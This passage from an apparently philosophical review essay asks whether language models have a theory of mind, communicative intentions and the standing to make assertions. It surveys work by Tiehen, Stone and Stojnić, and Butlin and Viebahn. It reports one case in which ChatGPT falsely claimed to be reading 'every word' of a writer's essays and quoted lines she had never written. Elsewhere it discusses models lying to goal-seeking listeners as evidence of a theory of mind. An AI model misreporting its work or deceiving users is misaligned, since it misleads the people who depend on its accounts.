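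2. A theory of mind, the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, is a theory of what causes what. Models therefore lack one.
3. Speech acts such as asserting and requesting require intentions about the audience's mental states, as Grice proposed.
4. A system without a theory of mind can't form such intentions, so models can't perform speech acts.

Tiehen takes the first step from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on any given day if the church had held prayers for it in the previous month. The records alone don't show whether the prayers brought the rain. The researchers who studied them think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain.

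This step is the easiest to challenge. Models learn from texts that include accounts of experiments and statements about causes, such as that a drought made people pray. Tiehen could answer that a model learns only which words go together. But reinforcement learning also lets a model act and be rewarded according to what it did, which is closer to doing an experiment than to reading church records.

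The other steps rely on disputed theories. Some psychologists think people understand others by simulating them, without using a causal theory. Some philosophers think to assert something is to express a belief, which might not require thinking about the audience's beliefs. Tiehen acknowledges these alternatives, and no finding about language models could settle these disputes.

His claim about theory of mind is easier to test. Models often pass false-belief tests. In one, Alice saves a photo in a shared folder and Bob secretly moves it. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder. Tiehen suggests that models can do this by learning how words such as "believe" and "want" are used. Those words appear in the text, whereas people have to infer mental states they cannot see.

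Moore and colleagues' persuasion game offers some support, since o3 did far better against the programmed listener when it could read what the listener knew and valued than when it had to ask. But even with that information, o3 had to work out which facts would change the listener's choice, which looks like reasoning about how beliefs and desires cause actions.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested more directly whether a model has a consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions about what people would do often did not match the mental states it inferred from their actions. These results support Tiehen's view of GPT-4o, an older model, but not his claim that all models trained in the usual way must have the same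 limitation. A newer model that passed such tests consistently would be evidence against that claim.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement about whether models have a theory of mind to the lack of a clear definition of "having" one. A model could match people's answers but arrive at them differently. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) considers arguments that models have no mental states because their humanlike behaviour breaks down in new situations or has a simpler cause. It finds neither argument decisive.

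Tiehen also says that a system with a theory of mind should use it all the time, by lying, pleading, making threats or trading information to achieve its goals. He finds little evidence that models do this, but accepts that regular deception in pursuit of goals would count against his view and would be much stronger evidence of a theory of mind than passing false-belief tests. High persuasion rates alone are weaker evidence, since a model can change minds by supplying many facts. Lying only to listeners who lack the information to detect the lie would be a better sign.

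### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbots produce meaningful language.
- Language is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbots produce meaningful language. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, two philosophers whom Stone and Stojnić discuss, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent and so has intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that producing meaningful language requires intentions, for people as well as chatbots.

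Their evidence comes from human mistakes. Suppose a doctor means to text her child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends the message to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The doctor did not mean to tell the nurse anything, but it would be strange to call the message meaningless. Similarly, a quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the cat family, but says "rats" by accident, has said something false and would lose the point.

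On Stone and Stojnić's account, a speaker produces a particular word when the mental process behind the utterance selects it from a stored vocabulary. The word gets its meaning from the conventions of the language and from the chain of use through which the speaker learned it. Language models have something comparable. During training, a model learns to represent "racket" differently near words such as "tennis" and "serve" than near "din" and "banging". It can then select one of the two words spelled "racket" when it writes.

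This account also explains Sita's mistake. She said something false because her mind selected the word for the animal, whether or not that selection counts as an intention. The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's "implicit intention" is an internal representation that explains what a speaker says, and Stone and Stojnić's word selection is much the same kind of process. Evidence that a model represents "rabbit" before writing it supports Stone and Stojnić's description of how models produce words. The two sides disagree about whether such a process is enough for meaning, and this evidence does not settle that question.

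*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from older theories. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, for instance, holds that a word's meaning depends on its history of use and reproduction. Communicative intentions may then be one source of meaning, but the words a model produces would get their meaning from another.

Stone and Stojnić think that people can criticise what chatbots say only if the chatbots' words have meaning, because a statement has to mean something to be false. For example, in 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It falsely told her that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written.

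They set aside whether the chatbot itself meant anything, but give reasons to doubt that it has communicative intentions. One reason is that an intention involves commitment. A person who intends to go to Paris stops considering holidays that would rule it out. Training a model to write highly rated text does not obviously produce such commitments.

Experiments on adaptation could test this doubt. If a buyer model kept to its price limit through several refusals, and considered only offers below it, the limit would be working like a commitment. So would Mrs Vane's guilt, if a storytelling model could no longer use the coat as a clue but kept her guilty and found other evidence against her. Neither result would affect Stone and Stojnić's main thesis, because they hold that the sentences have meaning either way.

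### Answering for a claim

Some accounts of assertion depend less on what happens inside a speaker. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose that a speaker can assert something only if its output has the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction the speaker. They argue that a model trained only to predict the next token fails the first requirement, and that a model also trained to be correct may meet it but fails the second, because people still can't sanction the model.

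No latent plan could change this verdict, and neither could most examples of adaptation. A model may raise its offer when a seller refuses it, but the seller isn't holding the model responsible for anything it said. A more relevant case would be a chatbot that had a lasting reputation it could lose by lying, and that behaved differently as a result. Philosophers would still have to decide whether losing a reputation is a sanction for something that may not care about it.

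A chatbot can also make a claim on somebody else's behalf. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that an account has no fees, the assertion may be the bank's. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that people can't make sense of these conversations without attributing the words to the chatbot itself. It concludes that people must either broaden their idea of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak.

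Some positions fall between full assertion and none. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously both the case for chatbot assertion and the objections to it, and Tiehen credits them with the idea of "proto-assertion", which demands less than assertion. A chatbot that answers questions and withdraws claims when someone refutes them is responding to the norms of conversation, even if it doesn't treat its claims as commitments. For anyone who rejects Grice's requirements, this may be enough to count as taking part in a conversation. On that view, how consistently models correct themselves is relevant evidence, but whether they chose their words in advance is not.

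### The intentions of authors and characters

A model might also represent communicative intentions without having any. People wrote its training text to inform, persuade or deceive one another, so representing a writer's aim would help it predict what came next. For example, when it writes Mrs Vane's claim that she walked from the ferry, it may represent that she wants the detective to believe her. That would be a communicative intention in Grice's sense, but it would be Mrs Vane's, and the model need not share it, just as a novelist need not share a character's intentions.

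The same reasoning applies to the helpful assistant in a chatbot. Developers train the model to continue conversations as this assistant would, so the assistant can be seen as a role the model plays. "I want to help you" would then express the assistant's wishes much as a line in a play expresses a character's. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) explains chatbots in terms of make-believe, which resembles Hattiangadi and Schoubye's suggestion that readers pretend somebody wrote the words. One difficulty with comparing the model to an actor is that an actor has a life and aims outside the play, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a model.

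Researchers could test whether a model uses a represented intention by changing it. If they changed Mrs Vane's intention from deceiving to confessing, and her words changed accordingly, the representation would be helping to produce what she says. But the result would be the same whether the intention belonged to the model or only to the character.

Researchers could learn more by having one model play a buyer, a seller and a bystander in the same negotiation. If its aims belong to the characters, they should change with the role. If all three characters steered the conversation toward the same outcome, and nothing in their instructions explained it, the aim would be hard to attribute to any one of them.
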